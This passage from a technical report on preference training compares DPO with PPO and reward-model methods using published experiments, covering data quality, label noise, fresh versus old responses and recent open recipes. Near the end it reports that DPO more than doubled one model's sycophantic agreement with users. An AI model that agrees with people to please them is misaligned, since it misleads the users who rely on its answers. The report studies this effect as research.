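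These models are old, so a project today might see a different gap. In a repeat with Llama 3 8B, the methods ranked in the same order, with DPO scoring 64.1, PPO 64.9, and PPO with the larger reward model 65.8. A team with weak data would have gained more by improving it than by switching to PPO.

### How good the chosen response has to be

Pan and colleagues find that the quality of the chosen response matters most in DPO. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on UltraFeedback pairs and scored each response with a 27-billion-parameter reward model. They varied the quality of the chosen response separately from the gap in quality between the two responses.

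Improving the chosen responses, while keeping the gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses about constant, raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap with the same chosen responses raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. The two changes weren't equally large, but improving the chosen responses still had the larger effect after adjusting for this. Each point of reward-model score raised the win rate by 2.3 to 4.0 points when it improved the chosen response, and by 0.3 to 0.9 points when it widened the gap.

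A formula helps to explain this. If chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected ones independently from $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

DPO raises the probability of responses that are more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. Making the rejected responses even worse changes the ratio of chosen to rejected frequency mainly for responses that were already unlikely to be chosen. If good responses are rare among the chosen ones, training on the data does little to make them more probable.

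This seems to conflict with the delta-learning experiments of Geng and colleagues, who improved a policy with chosen responses from a smaller model. The findings are compatible if a policy can learn from the difference within a pair alone, but learns more when the chosen response is better. In Pan and colleagues' data, even pairing the worst response with a low-quality one raised the win rate from 12.7% to 25.8%, and pairing it with the best raised the rate to 36.5%.

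A buyer should therefore spend part of the budget on generating good responses. Sampling eight responses to a prompt and having people compare two good ones may improve DPO more than collecting a second label on a mediocre pair. The two responses still have to differ enough for the label to be informative.

### Whether DPO tolerates label noise less

Ivison and colleagues' five-dataset comparison gives little support to the common claim that DPO is more sensitive to data quality than PPO, although Pan and colleagues cite the paper as part of the evidence for it. From the worst dataset to the best, the average score rose by 6.3 points for both methods.

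The safety results fit the claim better. Training on Chatbot Arena votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO, but only to 79.4 with PPO. Those votes weren't necessarily mistakes, since Ivison and colleagues suspect that the site's volunteers preferred more toxic answers. PPO was less affected by data that rewarded the wrong thing, but this doesn't show that it tolerates random mistakes.

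There is no obvious reason to expect random labelling mistakes to affect the two methods differently in the first step. The reward model and DPO use the same loss on the same labels, so a given error rate destroys about the same share of the information. At a 16% error rate, each method needs up to 2.2 times as many labels. In the sparse example, that would raise the error from $1{,}000/n$ to about $2{,}200/n$ for DPO and from $69/n$ to about $150/n$ for the reward model. The ratio stays the same but the absolute gap grows, so DPO can look especially sensitive to noise when it only had more error to begin with.

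The experiments on flipped labels described earlier don't settle the matter, because none of them trained both kinds of policy on the same corrupted data. Work on robust versions of DPO doesn't either. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a public-health task to test DPO-PRO, which guards against shifts in the preference labels. Plain DPO did best with clean labels, and DPO-PRO overtook it as noise increased. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), every version of DPO-PRO beat plain DPO under heavy noise. Neither comparison includes reward-model RL.

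*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) lists several more corrections, including PerpCorrect, which looks for wrong labels by comparing how predictable the two responses are. The number of such methods may have strengthened DPO's reputation for being fragile, but many of them would also work on a reward model's loss.

Reward models do have a practical advantage with noisy data because, as described earlier, a team can use one to find doubtful labels before training any policy.

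### Old responses and fresh ones

Fresh responses from the current policy helped in most of the experiments so far, but they don't suit every model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO on either UltraFeedback's existing responses or each model's own. A small preference model, PairRM, labelled both kinds of pair, so the same standard applied to both. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

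| Model | Before DPO | After DPO on existing responses | After DPO on its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr 7B, before preference training | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Llama 3, which had already been trained extensively, improved three times as much when trained on its own responses as on older ones written by other models. Zephyr initially improved more with the older responses. After one round on those, a second round on its own fresh responses raised its score from 20.8% to 33.3%, while a second round on older ones raised it only to 23.8%. Phi-2 got worse when trained on its own responses, both at the start and after a round on older ones.

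Sun and colleagues describe two stages, in which a model first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer and later needs high-quality examples close to what it already writes. They propose an algorithm to detect when the first stage ends. Pan and colleagues' result suggests a simpler check: use the same reward model to score the policy's best responses and the chosen responses in the old data. If the old responses score clearly higher, the policy can still learn from them.

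On-policy and off-policy data can also be mixed. With high-quality chosen responses, Pan and colleagues found that making 10% of the data on-policy raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, but truthfulness fell slightly. Raising the share to 20% did no better. With low-quality chosen responses, making 10% of the data on-policy added only about two percentage points to the win rate.

### Online and iterative DPO

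A team can combine a reward model with DPO's simpler training. This is the middle course that Swamy and colleagues used for their summaries:

1. Train a reward model on human comparisons, or take an existing one.
2. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Have the reward model score them, and make the best one chosen and the worst one rejected.
4. Run DPO on these pairs.
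5. Repeat with the updated policy.

*Online DPO* generates new responses at every training step, while *iterative DPO* works through a whole batch of prompts before generating more. There are many options in between.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta varied how often the policy generated new responses. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the methods they tested included GRPO, a relative of PPO that needs no value model because it compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. An existing 8-billion-parameter reward model scored responses to everyday requests, and in separate runs a program checked answers to mathematics problems.

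| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO, all responses from the starting model | 53.2 | 39.4 | 53.7 |
| DPO with new responses every 10 steps | 81.6 | 61.1 | 57.2 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 58.1 |

The offline version used the same scoring, so its low results come from stale responses rather than the lack of a reward model. The ranking of the methods with fresh responses isn't settled. When GPT-4o replaced GPT-4 as the judge, GRPO led on Arena-Hard with 54.3, against 50.4 for online DPO. On mathematics, refreshing the responses every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing them at every step. Refreshing less often can reduce costs, because a team can generate large batches in parallel instead of synchronising generation with training. The experiments still used 32 H200 GPUs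 for training and at least 8 for generation, so this is far from the cheapest form of DPO.

Online DPO can't always fully replace reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues show that online DPO's loss approximates the reinforcement learning objective if pairs are sampled suitably, but this approximation can get worse as reward gaps grow. In their GPT-2 tests, reinforcement learning clearly did better when they multiplied the rewards by four.

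No person judges the new pairs, so the next policy learns the reward model's mistakes. The large gains on AlpacaEval may partly reflect preferences that the reward model and the AI judge share. A project can guard against this by sending a few hundred fresh pairs to annotators after each round. At general-project rates, 500 pairs cost about $4,200, and the project can use them both to test the reward model and as on-policy data to retrain it.

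### What recent open recipes use

In 2024, Ivison and colleagues, mostly from the Allen Institute for AI, recommended PPO with a large reward model. The institute instead trained its later Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 models with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. PPO's biggest gains in the 2024 study included coding and reasoning, where a program can often do the checking, so RLVR may now provide much of the benefit that made a learned reward model worthwhile.

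*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that DPO followed by RLVR gave the best overall results, and that DPO was a better starting point for RLVR than supervised fine-tuning alone. On tests where RLVR didn't improve scores, such as AlpacaEval, the model that had been through DPO often started with a higher score and kept its lead.

Hardly any of this DPO data needs a human annotator. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3's set includes 125,000 delta-learning pairs, in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen responses and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected responses. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs. The paper also reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement, meaning agreement with users to please them, more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RLVR.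 Training only on the GPT-judged pairs raised the rate less than training only on the delta-learning pairs. The increase was unintended, and a modest set of human comparisons aimed at sycophancy might have caught it earlier.

Some newer projects use DPO to avoid reinforcement learning. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains an agent that does online research, where each attempt is long and expensive. The fine-tuned model made several attempts at each task, and the developers paired the two best-scoring attempts with the two worst. After removing ties, they had about 21,000 pairs for offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues would expect fresh attempts to help especially on such long tasks, so training offline probably lowers performance somewhat.

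These recipes are evidence about what works for general assistants whose developers can use strong models and automatic checks, but they offer little evidence about what works for a project that needs a hospital's or a law firm's own judgements.

### Four common situations

Plain DPO is a sensible first run in nearly every case because it costs little and provides a baseline for the other methods. After that, the choice depends mostly on whether a reward model can reliably score the current policy's responses. A human audit like the one described for AI judges can test this, using a few hundred comparisons where labels are scarce.

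When expert labels are scarce, the results of Shi and colleagues and of Swamy and colleagues favour training a reward model, and the computing cost is small compared with the experts' pay. An existing reward model is a better starting point than an untrained one because it has already learned much of what makes an answer correct. With old data, the first thing to check is who wrote the responses. The gains from DPO can also vary widely between datasets. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, DPO raised a Llama model's average over 14 benchmarks from 50.1 to 54.0 with TuluDPO, but only to 50.4 with HelpSteer.

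| Situation | First choice | Where to spend the next labels | When to change course |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Few expert labels** | Fine-tune an existing reward model on them, then run online DPO with a firm KL penalty | Expert judgements of the newest policy's responses | Use plain DPO if the reward model ranks held-out expert pairs no better than DPO's implicit reward |
| **Many noisy labels** | Train a reward model, test it on a small clean set, and filter or relabel disputed pairs before training a policy; with little computing power, use a robust form of DPO | The clean test set, then disputed pairs | Collect new labels under better instructions if annotators share a bias, since no loss function will remove it |
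| **A large stock of old pairs** | Run DPO on them if their chosen responses beat the policy's own; otherwise use them only to train a reward model | Fresh pairs from the policy after the first round | Stop using the old data if the reward model it produces disagrees with people about fresh responses |
| **A strong AI judge** | Run online or iterative DPO, with the judge labelling fresh responses; train a reward model on its labels if judging is too slow | A human audit, especially of taste, flattery and local rules | Return to human labels wherever the audit shows that the judge and the users want different things |
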